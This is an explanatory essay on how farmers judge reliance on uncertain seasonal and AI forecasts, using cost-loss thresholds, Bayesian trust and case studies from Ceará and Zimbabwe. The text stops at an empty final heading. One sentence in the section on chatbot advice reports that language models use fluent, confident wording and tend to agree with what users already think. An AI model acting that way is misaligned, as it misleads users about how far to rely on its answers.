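# How farmers and other lay users decide how far to rely on uncertain AI advice

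## What it means to rely on an uncertain forecast

A maize farmer in southern Zimbabwe has to choose her seed before she knows how much rain the season will bring. An ordinary variety yields more if the rains are good, but a drought-tolerant one loses much less if they fail. The best information she can get before buying is a forecast that gives only the odds of good or poor rains.

Weather services have issued such forecasts to farmers in the tropics for decades, and since 2025 AI has helped to make some of them. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind an Indian government programme that sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start. Most people who receive forecasts like these have no training in statistics, and their living depends on what they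 do next. They may rely on the advice too much or too little. Judging which requires first working out how much they should rely on it, and that takes two small calculations, one about money and one about trust.

### What a seasonal forecast contains

Unlike tomorrow's weather report, a seasonal forecast looks weeks to months ahead, at a coming season's total rainfall or the date its rains will begin. Simon Mason of the IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, compares it to predicting the result of a soccer match, which a person can do with some success without knowing where the ball will be at any given moment. Seasonal forecasts work, where they do, because ocean temperatures change slowly and affect the odds of rain for months at a time. The best-known example is El Niño, an unusual warming of the Pacific near the equator, which makes dry seasons more likely in much of southern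 Africa and wet ones more likely in much of eastern Africa at the end of the year.

The tilt is rarely strong enough to support a forecast of an exact amount. Instead, forecasters divide the rainfall totals from a thirty-year period, currently 1991 to 2020, into the driest third (below normal), the middle third (near normal) and the wettest third (above normal). They then give the chance that the coming season will fall into each category. Because each category covers a third of the record, each has a one-in-three chance when forecasters have no other information. The maps in IRI's *seasonal climate forecasts* show in white the places where forecasters have nothing to add to the historical record. A probabilistic forecast like this gives the chance of each outcome, while a deterministic forecast names only one, such as "a dry season".

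The percentages in a seasonal forecast come largely from counting how many runs of a climate model end in each category. In an example from the UK Met Office's *Seasonal forecast calibration*, five of 42 runs end below normal, 17 near normal and 20 above normal. After rounding, the forecast is 10%, 40% and 50%.

Public forecasts vary in how precisely they state probabilities. ICPAC's *Technical Statement from the 74th Greater Horn of Africa Climate Outlook Forum* (2026), the joint outlook for eleven countries of eastern Africa, gives its wettest zone a 90% chance of above-normal rain for October to December 2026. It gives its driest zone a 45% chance of below-normal rain, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 20% chance of above-normal rain. The farmer in Zimbabwe gets no such figures. For the same three months, SADC's *Statement from the Thirty-Third Southern Africa Regional Climate Outlook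 Forum* (2026), from her region's intergovernmental body, puts her country under "increased chances of below-normal rainfall", with "high confidence". She can infer that the chance of a dry season is above one third, though not how far above. The "high confidence" is based on how well the forecasting methods agree, how they have performed before and what the experts think, but she could easily mistake it for a high chance of drought.

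A second mistake is to treat the chance of El Niño as the chance of drought. In May 2026, Zimbabwe's weather service reported an 88 to 94% chance that El Niño would develop and a 65% chance of reduced rainfall if it did, according to Zimbabwe Now's *El Niño Threat Looms Over 2026/27 Farming Season*. The chance of both together is therefore about 57 to 61%. Anyone who reads the 94% as the chance of drought overstates the risk by about half. By September, as CITE's *Zimbabwe warned of dry, erratic 2026/27 rainfall season* shows, ministers were telling the country to prepare for reduced rain, which is sound planning advice but leaves out the odds.

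Even if a farmer reads the percentages correctly, the forecast covers an area larger than her field. SADC warns users against applying its outlook to single countries, localities or single months. A seasonal total also leaves out when the rain will fall. Orlove and Tosteson (1999) pointed out in *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts* that a forecast for the whole season is of little use to someone who plans around rain at particular points in the season. Bulawayo24 reported that Zimbabwe's weather service refers people to its short-term forecasts for dry spells and the actual start of the rains.

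### Calibration and skill

Suppose a forecast gives a 45% chance of a dry season, and the season turns out not to be dry. That outcome alone cannot show the forecast was wrong, since the forecaster gave it better than even odds. To judge the forecaster, we need to check how often the season is dry across all the times they say 45%. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated chances match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance occur about seven times in ten. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared stated chances with outcomes for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher chance, but only about half the time when they gave it 80% or more, so they needed to adjust the percentages they gave.

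Calibration is a weak standard taken alone. A forecaster who gives every season a one-third chance of being dry will be perfectly calibrated as long as the climate holds steady, and will never help anyone to choose seed. Hence a second measure, skill: how much better a forecast scores than a stated baseline, usually the historical average. A common way to keep score is the one Brier proposed. For a single event it is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast chance and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a 45% forecast of a dry season:

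- the season is dry: (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025
- the season is not dry: (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025

A rival who always gives one third would score about 0.444 in a dry season and 0.111 in any other. The rival has no information, yet gets the better (lower) score when the season is not dry, which is the likelier outcome. The informed forecaster's advantage appears only in the average over many seasons. If 45% is the true chance, the informed forecaster averages 0.2475 and the rival 0.2611, which makes the informed forecast about 5% better. A few seasons of experience would hardly reveal such a small difference.

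Forecasts for the next few hours can do much better. In a worked example of ten rain forecasts, Brier got a score of 0.19, against 0.42 for giving the same 30% chance every time, an improvement of 55%. His original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the one-event version. He also noted that forecasters who give only chances of 0% or 100%, without the skill to justify them, score worse than they would by being honest about their doubt.

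A forecast's value to a farmer depends on her prior belief, meaning what she expected before hearing it, so the choice of baseline matters. Aitken and colleagues argue that the historical average can be a poor stand-in for that belief. A farmer who sees no rain in late June already knows that the monsoon is late, whatever its average date, so she learns nothing from a forecast that only confirms this.

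### When acting on a forecast pays

Suppose the drought-tolerant seed costs the farmer 20 in forgone yield, in any currency, and saves her 50 if the season is dry. If the chance of a dry season is p, the seed always costs 20 and saves 50 × p on average. The two are equal when p is 20/50, or 40%. This is her decision threshold, the probability above which she does better by planting the seed. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the general rule, which meteorologists call the cost-loss model. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the chance of the event exceeds C/L.

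With the usual 33% chance of a dry season, the seed returns about 17 on average, less than its price of 20, so she should not buy it. A forecast of 45% raises the average return to 22.5, so she should. Over twenty seasons with that forecast, she can expect nine dry ones, each leaving her 30 better off, and eleven others, each leaving her 20 worse off. She ends up 50 ahead, even though she regrets the purchase more often than not. A forecast event that does not happen is called a false alarm, and an event that happens without being forecast is called a miss. Buying the seed at a 45% forecast makes money on average even though it produces more false alarms than hits.

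Her neighbour farms wetter ground, and the same seed would save him only 30 in a dry season, so his threshold is 20/30, or 67%. At a 45% chance of a dry season, the seed would save him 13.5 on average but cost 20, so he is right not to buy it, even though he believes the forecast as much as she does.

The sums treat money as worth the same in every season, but it doesn't feel that way to a household that might go hungry. Aitken and colleagues give the example of two farmers facing a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start. One waits because she would lose her livelihood if the crop failed, while the other plants because she has a secure income off the farm. Fear of ruin is a good reason for a different threshold. Thresholds also vary with the decision. At a live event that Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) described, participants left a campsite at lower forecast probabilities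 than those at which they went to the beach.

A forecaster who announced only "a dry season" would lead both neighbours to the same decision, and one of them would be worse off. Palmer and Richardson found a similar problem in European rainfall forecasts for the summer of 2014. For users with very high or very low thresholds, a single-outcome forecast was worth less than knowing how often it usually rains, while a probabilistic forecast had value for a much wider range of users. They also report that, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a forecast's value to its users equals its skill as measured by the Brier score. Skill therefore summarises a forecast's value across all these possible users and can be a bad guide to what it is worth to any one of them.

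### How much trust an error should cost

We have not yet questioned the 45%. In practice the farmer must also decide whether to trust the forecaster, and she has to judge that mostly from outcomes.

Take a simpler forecaster, one who names a single category each year. The farmer considers two possibilities. Either the forecaster is good and right 70% of the time, or the forecaster is guessing and right one third of the time. She gives these even odds. A good forecaster errs 30% of the time and a guesser 67%, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her belief that the forecaster is good becomes:

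- after one error: (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.67) ≈ 31%
- after one success: (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 68%

It is therefore reasonable for a farmer to lose some trust after a failure, and she would be wrong to ignore the error entirely. If a success follows the error, her confidence returns to about 49%, almost where it began, but two errors in a row lower it to 17%. Her history with the forecaster also matters a great deal. If she had first seen seven of ten forecasts come right, she would be 94% confident, and one more error would lower that only to 88%.

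She may also have reason to act on a forecast after her trust in the forecaster has fallen. If she is 31% sure of the forecaster, she should expect the next forecast to be right with a chance of 0.31 × 70% + 0.69 × 33%, or about 45%. If the forecaster now announces a dry season, and is as reliable about dry seasons as about others, this chance still meets her threshold of 40% and she should buy the seed. A second consecutive error would bring it just below 40%. Her neighbour, whose threshold is 67%, would need to be about 91% sure of the forecaster before acting.

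When a forecaster has given odds, a season that goes the other way is much weaker evidence against them than it would be after a flat prediction. Suppose the forecast gave a 45% chance of a dry season, and the season was not dry. That outcome had a 55% chance if the forecast was sound and a 67% chance if it was worthless and the usual odds applied. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the forecaster should therefore drop only to 45%. A farmer who heard "45%" as "drought" will lose far more trust than that, and her reaction will seem reasonable to her.

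The formula is too simple because it treats all errors alike, even when their causes are known. The National Research Council's *Making Climate Forecasts Matter* (1999) describes a case from the Yakima valley in Washington State. In 1977, the federal Bureau of Reclamation forecast that irrigation water would be less than half of normal, and told farmers with junior water rights to expect 6% of their usual share. Farmers drilled wells at $25,000 to $250,000 each, and some left land unplanted. Supplies came to almost 83% of normal, and the junior holders received 70% of their share. The bureau had left return flow out of its estimate and had communicated the uncertainty poorly, so bad luck had little to do with what happened. The farmers, who sued for more than $20 million, had reason to lower their trust in the bureau by more than one ordinary miss would warrant.

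Some researchers now account for falling trust when they estimate what forecasts are worth. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, for example, includes a drop in trust after repeated false alarms. Users plausibly do react this way, but judging whether they withdraw too much trust requires a benchmark like the one above.

### Overreliance, underreliance and how to tell

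In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may follow advice she does not much trust because it saves time or because she has no better option.

Research on AI advice usually judges reliance by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) illustrates over-reliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Judging reliance this way works reasonably well for a diagnosis that the doctor could have checked, but badly for a rain forecast. A farmer who buys seed when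 the forecast gives a 45% chance of rain would count as over-reliant in 55 seasons out of 100 and as sensible in the other 45, even though she made the same decision for the same good reason each time.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition and judge reliance against what a rational person with the same information would do, rather than by the outcome. By their definition, someone over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the rational person would when its recommendation differs from her own choice. They measure the damage in lost payoff, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options counts for little. They also separate following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases, which a simple tally would mix up. A farmer might follow the forecast in the right number of seasons,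 say four out of ten, but pick the wrong four.

Appropriate reliance means giving advice the weight that its reliability and one's own stakes justify. Overreliance means giving it more weight than that, and underreliance means giving it less. The neighbour in the calculations above would overrely if he treated a 45% chance as a certainty and bought the seed, as would anyone who took one success as proof that a forecaster is reliable. The first farmer would underrely if she ignored a sound 45% forecast, or if she stopped listening to a forecaster with a long good record after one bad year.

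Sales of drought-tolerant seed therefore do not measure reliance on a forecast, because two neighbours can both be right when only one of them buys it. Many people also cannot act on what they believe. allAfrica (2026) carried a report that farmers across the continent were adopting fewer drought-tolerant crops, partly because of poor information, counterfeit products and weak distribution, none of which concerns trust in forecasts. The National Research Council noted that most farmers in semi-arid South Asia could expect a profit even in a dry year and could do nothing useful before the monsoon arrived, so a long-range forecast might be of no use to them however good it was.

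Aitken and colleagues defend changed decisions as a test of whether a forecast benefits farmers, provided the farmers understand it correctly. That is a fair test for their purpose, which is to find out whether a forecast is worth sending. But a measure of reliance can't assume that farmers understand the forecast, because a farmer who mistakes a 45% chance for certainty changes her decision too.

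One season's harvest is also a poor guide to whether a farmer was right to rely on a forecast. Drought-tolerant seed works like insurance, and Aitken and colleagues point out that lower yields among farmers who respond to a forecast may only show that they chose protection they turned out not to need. In the current southern African season, for example, *SA’s crops get an early boost despite El Niño fears* (Sihlobo, 2026) reports that rain had improved soil moisture and dam levels in South Africa by 30 November 2026, though drought was still possible into early 2027. A farmer who bought drought-tolerant seed in October may already regret it, but the season has months to run, and her choice would still be a good one even if the rain continued. To judge that choice, a researcher would have to know what she believed before and after the forecast, what she stood to lose and which seeds she could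 buy.

### What farmers can show about AI advice

For decades, farmers who use seasonal forecasts have acted on uncertain advice from a source whose workings they cannot inspect, as many more people now do with AI systems. They do this each year with their own income at stake, and afterwards they can see whether it rained. Researchers can also check the record of past forecasts. IRI, for example, publishes verifications of its forecasts going back to 1998.

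Chatbot advice differs from a seasonal forecast in several ways. A seasonal forecast is public and the same for a whole region, so neighbours can compare notes on it and remember together when it fails. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer that nobody else may ever see. A farmer can also question a chatbot, which she cannot do with a printed forecast. The conversation could help her connect the odds to her own costs, but it could also mislead her in ways a map cannot. Ibrahim and colleagues point to fluent and confident wording that users take for accuracy, answers that are only partly correct, and a tendency to agree with what the user already thinks. They add that language models cannot yet state their own uncertainty reliably, whereas a forecaster's percentages can be tested against recorded rainfall. In all these respects, the AI monsoon forecasts sent to Indian farmers are closer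 to the older forecasts than to chatbots, because each was a short message about the chance of a weather event, and farmers would soon see whether it happened.

The pace of learning also differs. Ten seasonal forecasts take ten years, and by the arithmetic above, a careful farmer may need about that long to be sure that a forecaster is good. A chatbot user can collect ten answers in an afternoon, but for questions about, say, a career or a relationship, there may never be an outcome that shows whether the advice was right.

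## Ceará, Brazil: trust in a state forecast after it failed

Farmers in Ceará, a state in Brazil's semi-arid northeast, began to hear regular seasonal forecasts from FUNCEME, the state's meteorological agency, around 1990. By the end of the decade, very few of them believed the forecasts. The state government used the forecasts to decide, among other things, when poor farmers could have seed. The usual explanation for the distrust, that farmers did not forgive the agency for getting a season badly wrong, leaves out this use of the forecasts.

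### From cloud seeding to forecasts

Ceará gets most of its rain between February and May, when a belt of tropical rain reaches its southernmost position. In El Niño years the belt tends to stay too far north. Sixteen of the 17 El Niño episodes between 1906 and 1985 coincided with unusually dry years in the region, according to *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, a report by Lemos, Nelson and colleagues on a project by the University of Arizona and the Federal University of Ceará. Few farming areas have such a strong signal to forecast from. Even so, a few dry weeks at the wrong stage can ruin a crop in a year of average rain. People there call this a green drought.

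The state created FUNCEME in 1972 to seed clouds, and politicians used to request flights over their strongholds near elections. The agency switched from cloud seeding to forecasting in the late 1980s. Each year, before the rains, forecasters from the northeastern states met, marked each ocean and wind indicator as favourable, neutral or unfavourable, and agreed on an outlook. Lemos and colleagues describe this outlook as likelihoods for five categories of rainfall. CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work* (2023), an anthropologist's history of the agency, describes the early outlooks as three scenarios with no probabilities attached. Either way, accounts of the forecasts remembered as failures give only a category, with no percentage, so nobody can now check whether those forecasts were well calibrated.

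The agency's reputation rested on its drought forecast for 1992. It issued the forecast in December 1991, and the governor toured the state urging farmers to plant hardier crops. Orlove and Tosteson repeat the figures that made this famous: grain production fell by only 18% in 1992, compared with 85% in the dry year of 1987, when nobody had applied a forecast. Lemos and colleagues could not reproduce these figures. Official data put the 1992 harvest at 61% of the average and the 1987 harvest at 36%, a much smaller difference. Many farmers also planted seed they had saved themselves, which limited how much the government could have affected the harvest.

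### Who decided when to plant

The forecasts mattered to farmers mainly through a state programme called Hora de Plantar ("time to plant"), which began in 1988 or 1989. Registered smallholders could get improved maize, bean and rice seed for up to two hectares, at half the market price or in exchange for grain. The rural development department held the seed until it judged that the rains had truly begun. From 1992 it used a FUNCEME soil moisture model and released seed to a municipality once the soil there was moist enough for a crop to survive at least eleven days without rain. Most municipalities had a single rain gauge, in the main town.

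It is unclear how much the seasonal forecast itself mattered. It was not an input to the soil model, but FUNCEME staff said that a dry forecast could lower the eleven-day requirement so that farmers could use whatever rain came. Farmers nevertheless believed that FUNCEME was withholding their seed. They had some grounds for this, because bank managers and extension agents (the government's farming advisers) admitted to the researchers that they had cited the forecast when refusing credit and seed.

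The department wanted to avoid wasting seed on early showers. For a farmer, replanting was an ordinary expense in most years, but missing the rain could mean no food. As one told the researchers, "even if I plant and lose, at least I have a chance." Her threshold for planting was therefore low, and she could be right to plant on rain that the department reasonably distrusted. The programme imposed one threshold on everyone who depended on its seed.

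### Four disputed forecasts

Newspapers usually cut FUNCEME's outlooks down to "it will rain" or "there will be drought". What happened next differed from year to year.

In 1993, FUNCEME forecast normal rain and an end to the drought. Ceará received 420 mm over the year, 44% of its average and the lowest total in the 25 years of records that Lemos and colleagues reprint. Boa Viagem, in the dry centre of the state, got only 184 mm. People close to the agency told Orlove and Tosteson that its climate division had expected well below normal rain, but that senior officials feared a second drought forecast would hurt the governor. Orlove and Tosteson find this plausible, though they allow that ordinary forecast uncertainty may have played a part. Emergency drought programmes reached 11.6 million rural people across the northeast, but neither study estimates how much of the farmers' loss came from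 trusting the forecast.

In 1994, FUNCEME issued a preliminary forecast that pointed to drought in 1995. It later softened the forecast, but the public remembered the first version. Rainfall in 1995 was 1,083 mm, about 14% above average. Some farmers blamed FUNCEME and the seed programme for income they had lost by planting drought-resistant crops, which yield less in a good year.

For 1997, FUNCEME forecast "below average rainfall, irregularly distributed spatially and temporally". When it rained in many places in January, critics declared the forecast wrong, but the rain stopped in mid-season. The year's total was 709 mm, 75% of average, and the rain was very unevenly distributed. Limoeiro do Norte, in the east, had its third-driest year since 1974, while Parambu, in the west, got more rain than in 12 of the previous 19 years. The forecast was right for the state, including the unevenness,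 but a farmer in Parambu could fairly say that it did not describe the rain she got.

The farmers' losses that year came largely from the seed policy. The government had promised to deliver all the seed by 18 January, but distribution began in late February and reached some municipalities only in April. Farmers who had waited for the seed had little hope of a harvest. In the town of Tauá, farmers marched with a coffin with FUNCEME's name on it after the local bank refused them credit, reportedly because of the dry forecast. One state legislator proposed banning the agency from publishing forecasts.

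During a strong El Niño, FUNCEME forecast a drought for 1998. Many people doubted the forecast because some rain had already fallen. At a congress partly funded by the rural development department, local rain prophets predicted a normal season. The department released seed without waiting for FUNCEME's approval. Ceará received 493 mm of rain, about half its average, and production fell by 70% for maize and beans and by 50% for rice. The forecast was correct but made little difference, as none of the six local governments in the study had taken steps to prepare.

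### What 484 households said

In January and February 1998 the project team interviewed 484 farming households, about 80 in each of six municipalities with different climates. They drew the names at random from the membership lists of farmers' associations, to which nearly all farmers belonged. In 2000 they interviewed 120 households in two of the municipalities, including 54 from the first survey. The results below, from Lemos and colleagues, are percentages of households in the first survey.

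| Municipality | Knew of FUNCEME's activities | Believed its forecasts | Knew of rain prophets and traditional signs | Registered for state seed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limoeiro do Norte | 99 | 5 | 79 | 37 |
| Barbalha | 67 | 10 | 85 | 47 |
| Parambu | 95 | 6 | 80 | 21 |
| Boa Viagem | 90 | 4 | 86 | 54 |
| Itarema | 51 | 3 | 79 | 43 |
| Guaraciaba do Norte | 44 | 4 | 72 | 42 |
| All | 75 | 6 | 80 | 41 |

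Some farmers took the forecast as a sign that the opposite would happen. One said that whenever FUNCEME announced rain, he knew a drought was coming.

Farmers consistently trusted traditional methods more than FUNCEME's forecasts. Rain prophets are local people, mostly farmers, who predict the season from natural signs. *Previsões tradicionais de tempo e clima no Ceará* (Folhes and Donald, 2007) describes signs collected from the same interviews. An ovenbird's nest that faces west is a sign of rain. On the eve of St Lucy's day in December, people put out three lumps of salt to stand for January, February and March. The lump that is wettest by morning marks the month when the rains will start. The prophets made mistakes too, and some farmers complained that the signs had stopped working since people cleared the forest. But the public forgave the prophets more easily than FUNCEME, which claimed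 the authority of science. The agency had itself raised the standard people held it to, by promoting its forecasts as a protection against drought and by publicly dismissing the prophets as superstitious.

The anthropologist Pennesi (2013) studied why farmers in Ceará call the state's meteorologists liars. Pennesi points to three reasons: farmers distrust the government, they are disappointed when they hope for an optimistic prediction and don't get one, and they can turn to the prophets instead. Only some of this is about the forecasters' record.

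Lemos and colleagues concluded that most farmers had few ways to respond even to an accurate forecast. Only about 15% of the sample had irrigation, and 60% of households fell into the study's most vulnerable category, based on assets and income. A rancher could move cattle to a wetter state and a farmer with irrigation could change crops, but a family living on rain-fed maize and beans had no drought technology. According to Folhes and Donald, many farmers told interviewers that they would plant at the first rains even if a perfect forecast showed a drought, because not planting would leave the family without food.

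### What FUNCEME changed

After the criticism of 1997, the agency gave fewer interviews and relied on press releases. It also began training extension agents to explain the forecasts, and sent its scientists into the countryside to meet the people they were forecasting for. It used more technical, probabilistic language, which Orlove and Tosteson thought was safer for the agency but harder for the public to follow. In 2000 the rural development department distributed seed at the start of the season, before the forecast came out, and let farmers decide when to plant.

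In 2012, according to CASTAC, FUNCEME's forecasters stopped negotiating the outlook among themselves, and the agency began taking it directly from climate models. This leaves less room for the kind of pressure alleged in 1993. FUNCEME's forecast for February to April 2023 gave a 10% chance of below-average rain, 40% of average and 50% of above-average. The agency's president compared these chances to a pizza cut into three unequal slices, any of which may end up in front of you when the pizza is spun. He also asked journalists to make sure they understood the idea before publishing.

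Water managers became a more important audience for the forecasts. In the 1990s they had to make their main decisions by August, but the forecast came in December. By 2023 the state water company was using the forecasts to model how much water its reservoirs would hold. Broad, Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Climate, stream flow prediction and water management in northeast Brazil*, expected forecasts to become more valuable there as demand for water grew, but saw limited benefits for households that depended on rain alone. Relations with the prophets also improved. *Profetas da natureza* (2008) describes an annual meeting in Quixadá that brings them together with FUNCEME technicians.

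Clearer odds did not solve the problem that a forecast for a large area may not hold in a single municipality. In 2022 a woman in Piquet Carneiro told a CASTAC writer that FUNCEME's forecasts might work in other municipalities, but that when it predicted rain, "here it doesn't even drizzle".

### Did the errors destroy trust?

It is unclear how much of the distrust came from the 1993 error. FUNCEME was popular before it and widely disbelieved five years later, but the household survey had no earlier round, so nobody knows how many farmers believed the forecasts in 1992. Farmers had also seen more than one failure by 1998. By the Bayesian benchmark from the previous section, a farmer who began at even odds, then counted 1992 as a success and 1993, 1995 and 1997 as errors, should have been only about 16% confident in the agency. If she had counted 1997 as a success, which it was for the state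 as a whole, her confidence would have been 47%. Much of the distrust could therefore be a reasonable response to a poor record, made worse by misjudging the 1997 season. Isolating the effect of a single error takes a different kind of study, such as the one from Karnataka, India, described later.

The seed policy explains why farmers were so angry in a year when the forecast was right. The coffin in Tauá followed a refusal of credit. A farmer loses nothing from a bad forecast she ignores, but she cannot avoid its effects when a bank or government office uses it to make decisions about her credit or seed. The department also had little reason to be careful, since farmers suffered the losses when it released seed late and FUNCEME took the blame.

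Resentment over seed still cannot explain all the disbelief. Only 54% of the households had ever used government seed. Belief in the forecasts was no lower where more households had registered for seed. In Parambu, 21% had registered and 6% believed the forecasts, while in Barbalha 47% had registered and 10% believed them. With about 80 households in each place, 10% is only eight families, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Credit refusals and news coverage could also have spread the resentment to people outside the programme.

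Poverty best explains why so few farmers used the forecasts. In *How much do farmers trust scientific forecasts, and why?*, Taddei, Pfaff and colleagues (2011) report a later survey of 150 farmers in six rural municipalities of Ceará. These farmers said they trusted the meteorological agencies more than traditional methods, yet fewer than 10% had used a scientific forecast to plan their farming in 2009 or 2010. The 1998 survey used a different sample and different questions, so the two surveys do not prove that trust recovered, but they suggest that distrust was not the main reason farmers didn't use forecasts.

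Poverty is a weaker explanation for the distrust itself. Farmers with irrigation, who had more ways to respond, gave the agencies marks 40% lower on average than farmers without it. Poor farmers also paid attention to predictions, since more than 85% of those surveyed had used some traditional method in planning. Lemos and colleagues had earlier found that traditional knowledge did not seem to change planting decisions either, so "using" a prediction may sometimes have meant little more than taking an interest in it. But the traditional signs were relevant to a choice that farmers still had. Farmers use the lumps of salt to predict the month when the rains will start, while FUNCEME's forecast gave the odds for total rainfall over three months across the state.

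## Zimbabwe: a drought forecast taken as certain, and the workshops that followed

Many farmers in Zimbabwe came to see the forecast for the 1997–98 season as a failure. Forecasters had given a 50% chance that the season would be dry, but many farmers understood that there would be no rain. The percentages from this forecast are still available, whereas accounts of Ceará's failed forecasts give only a category, such as normal rain.

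### What the forecasters said

Several institutions were issuing competing forecasts for southern Africa, and decision-makers did not know which to trust. In September 1997, meteorologists from eleven countries met for five days in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, and worked out a single outlook with scientists from abroad. According to Orlove and Tosteson, this was the first regional forum of its kind anywhere. A strong El Niño had formed, and recent ones had brought low rainfall to much of the region.

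For Zimbabwe's main rains, the outlook gave a 50% chance of below-normal total rainfall, a 35% chance of near-normal and a 15% chance of above-normal. These figures come from an account published by Tudor Rose and written by Anthony Patt, who later ran experiments and workshops with Zimbabwean farmers. Patt gives the period as January to March, but the forum's statement, on the website of the US ocean and weather agency NOAA (1997), treats December to March as one period. The difference affects how good the forecast looks in hindsight.

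The forecast raised the chance of a below-normal season from the usual one-third to one-half. It gave no separate chance for a disaster like the drought of 1991–92. The forecasters were unsure how far north the severest dryness would reach, warned that local rainfall could differ, and told users to ask their national weather service what the outlook meant for them. When they met again in December, their models disagreed about Zimbabwe. They judged the risk of below-normal rain there to be a little lower than in September, but still "considerable", according to NOAA's copy of the update.

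### How even odds became a certain drought

The drought was in the news before the Kadoma meeting began. The Insider, a Zimbabwean news publication, reported that shares in the country's largest listed miller rose 19% in the week to 5 September, because millers do well when grain is scarce. Zimbabweans also remembered 1992, when families lived on yellow maize normally grown as animal feed.

Officials had their own reason to warn of drought. Orlove and Tosteson describe how the government kept exporting grain in 1991 despite early warnings of shortage, and later spent $340 million to import as much as it had sold for a quarter of that sum. In October 1997 its early warning unit acted sooner, urging farmers to plant early, choose drought-tolerant and fast-maturing varieties, conserve water and prepare to sell animals. Most of this was sensible advice for a 50% chance of a dry season, and newspapers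 and radio spread it widely.

People passed on the advice without the odds. Patt recalls reports of the "mother of all El Niños" and of catastrophic crop failures to come. Chimhete (1997) described forecasters as cautious in *Southern Africa Prepares for El Nino-Enduced Drought*, a feature for a Harare research centre, but wrote in the next sentence that weather patterns made "the inevitability of a severe drought extremely high". The Insider was calmer, reporting that charts it had seen pointed to normal to below-normal rain and that its sources saw no need to panic. It also mentioned people who expected rainfall to be as much as 57% below normal, though somebody may have mistaken a probability for an amount.

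Extension agents also turned the forecast into a deterministic one because they did not want to confuse farmers, according to *Understanding uncertainty* (Patt, 2001). A farmer could therefore hear of a coming drought from the radio, the government and her own adviser without ever hearing that it might not come. Patt reports that many farmers took the forecast to mean there would be no rains, though he does not give a number. Many had never been given a 50% forecast, so their overreliance began with the intermediaries, the people and bodies that pass on, reword or act on a forecast between its maker and its user.

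### What farmers and banks did

According to Orlove and Tosteson, smallholders in Zimbabwe's communal areas, most of them on dry land, planted about 20 to 30% less land than average, and their yields fell by about 40%. If those yields are per hectare, the harvest was between 42 and 48% of average. Planting the usual area at the same yields would have produced 60% of average, at least a quarter more food. This is a rough estimate, because the fields left empty may have been the poorest ones. Yields fell partly because farmers switched to drought-tolerant varieties and used fewer inputs such as fertiliser.

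Leaving a field empty is a much more drastic precaution than buying drought-tolerant seed. Suppose seed and labour cost 20, and the crop is worth 100 in a good season and nothing in a dry one. Planting is then profitable on average as long as the chance of a dry season is below 80%. If the crop is worth 30 in a dry season, planting is always profitable. A 50% chance of below-normal rain is therefore a poor reason to leave land empty, though a farmer who firmly believes no rain will come has good reason to do so.

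Some farmers planted less because they could not get credit. Banks feared that borrowers would be unable to repay after a drought, and they may have been right to worry. A hypothetical bank that charges 25% interest breaks even if 20% of its borrowers repay nothing. If half of them default after a dry season and none default after any other, the bank expects about 17% to default at the usual one-third chance of a dry season, and makes a profit. At a 50% chance it expects 25% to default, and makes a loss. A bank could therefore read the forecast correctly and still refuse loans for a crop that was well worth planting. Because some farmers lacked credit, the drop in planting overstates how far farmers themselves overrelied on the forecast, but nobody has separated the fields they left empty out of fear from those they could not afford to plant.

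Smallholders in South Africa's North-West province also reduced their planted area in 1997–98 after a campaign about El Niño. *Lessons from integrated seasonal forecast-crop modelling in Africa*, a review, takes this as proof that smallholders can make appropriate decisions with a forecast. But whether they responded well depends on what they could have harvested from the land they left unplanted.

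Zimbabwe's large commercial farmers suffered little damage that season. They planted early, switched to drought-tolerant crops and stored fodder. Many read about the forecast in their union's magazine, and some followed international climate websites, so they depended less on the radio version. They also owned much of the wetter, more fertile land, so better information may explain only part of the difference.

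### Was the forecast wrong?

Patt describes the summer rains as near normal, but Orlove and Tosteson put the season's total at 70 to 75% of average. If seasonal totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the driest third fall below about 87% of average, so this season would count as below normal. Both accounts can be right if they cover different months. November, January and March were wetter than usual, with very heavy rain in January. December, a critical month for crops, was very dry, February was drier than usual, and almost no rain fell in April.

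The drought was worse in the south, where many communal farmers live, and by March 1998 about 1.3 million people had applied for famine relief. Some farmers who followed the government's advice and planted early still had adequate harvests. Others complained that nobody had told them to stagger their planting dates, which would have suited a season of alternating wet and dry months better than planting less.

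Across the wider region, the drought that forecasters feared mostly did not occur. Lyon and Mason (2007), in *The 1997-98 summer rainfall season in southern Africa. Part I*, attribute the extra rain partly to an unusually strong low-pressure area over Angola, which drew moist air south. In *The 1997/98 Summer Rainfall Season in Southern Africa. Part II*, Lyon and Mason (2009) found that 18% of southern Africa had rainfall in the driest third of its record from January to March 1998, compared with about 52% in a typical earlier El Niño.

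The follow-up study also tested whether anyone could have forecast the outcome. Lyon and Mason ran three atmospheric models with the actual sea temperatures, which no forecaster could have known in September. Only three of 58 runs produced a dry area as small as the real one. Three of 27 runs did so in models that also forecast the ocean. Lyon and Mason conclude that the outcome may have been largely unpredictable months ahead, though they allow that the models may respond poorly to ocean temperatures. The 1997 outlook contained no known mistake, unlike the Yakima water forecast, which left out a source of supply.

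### How much trust the season should have cost

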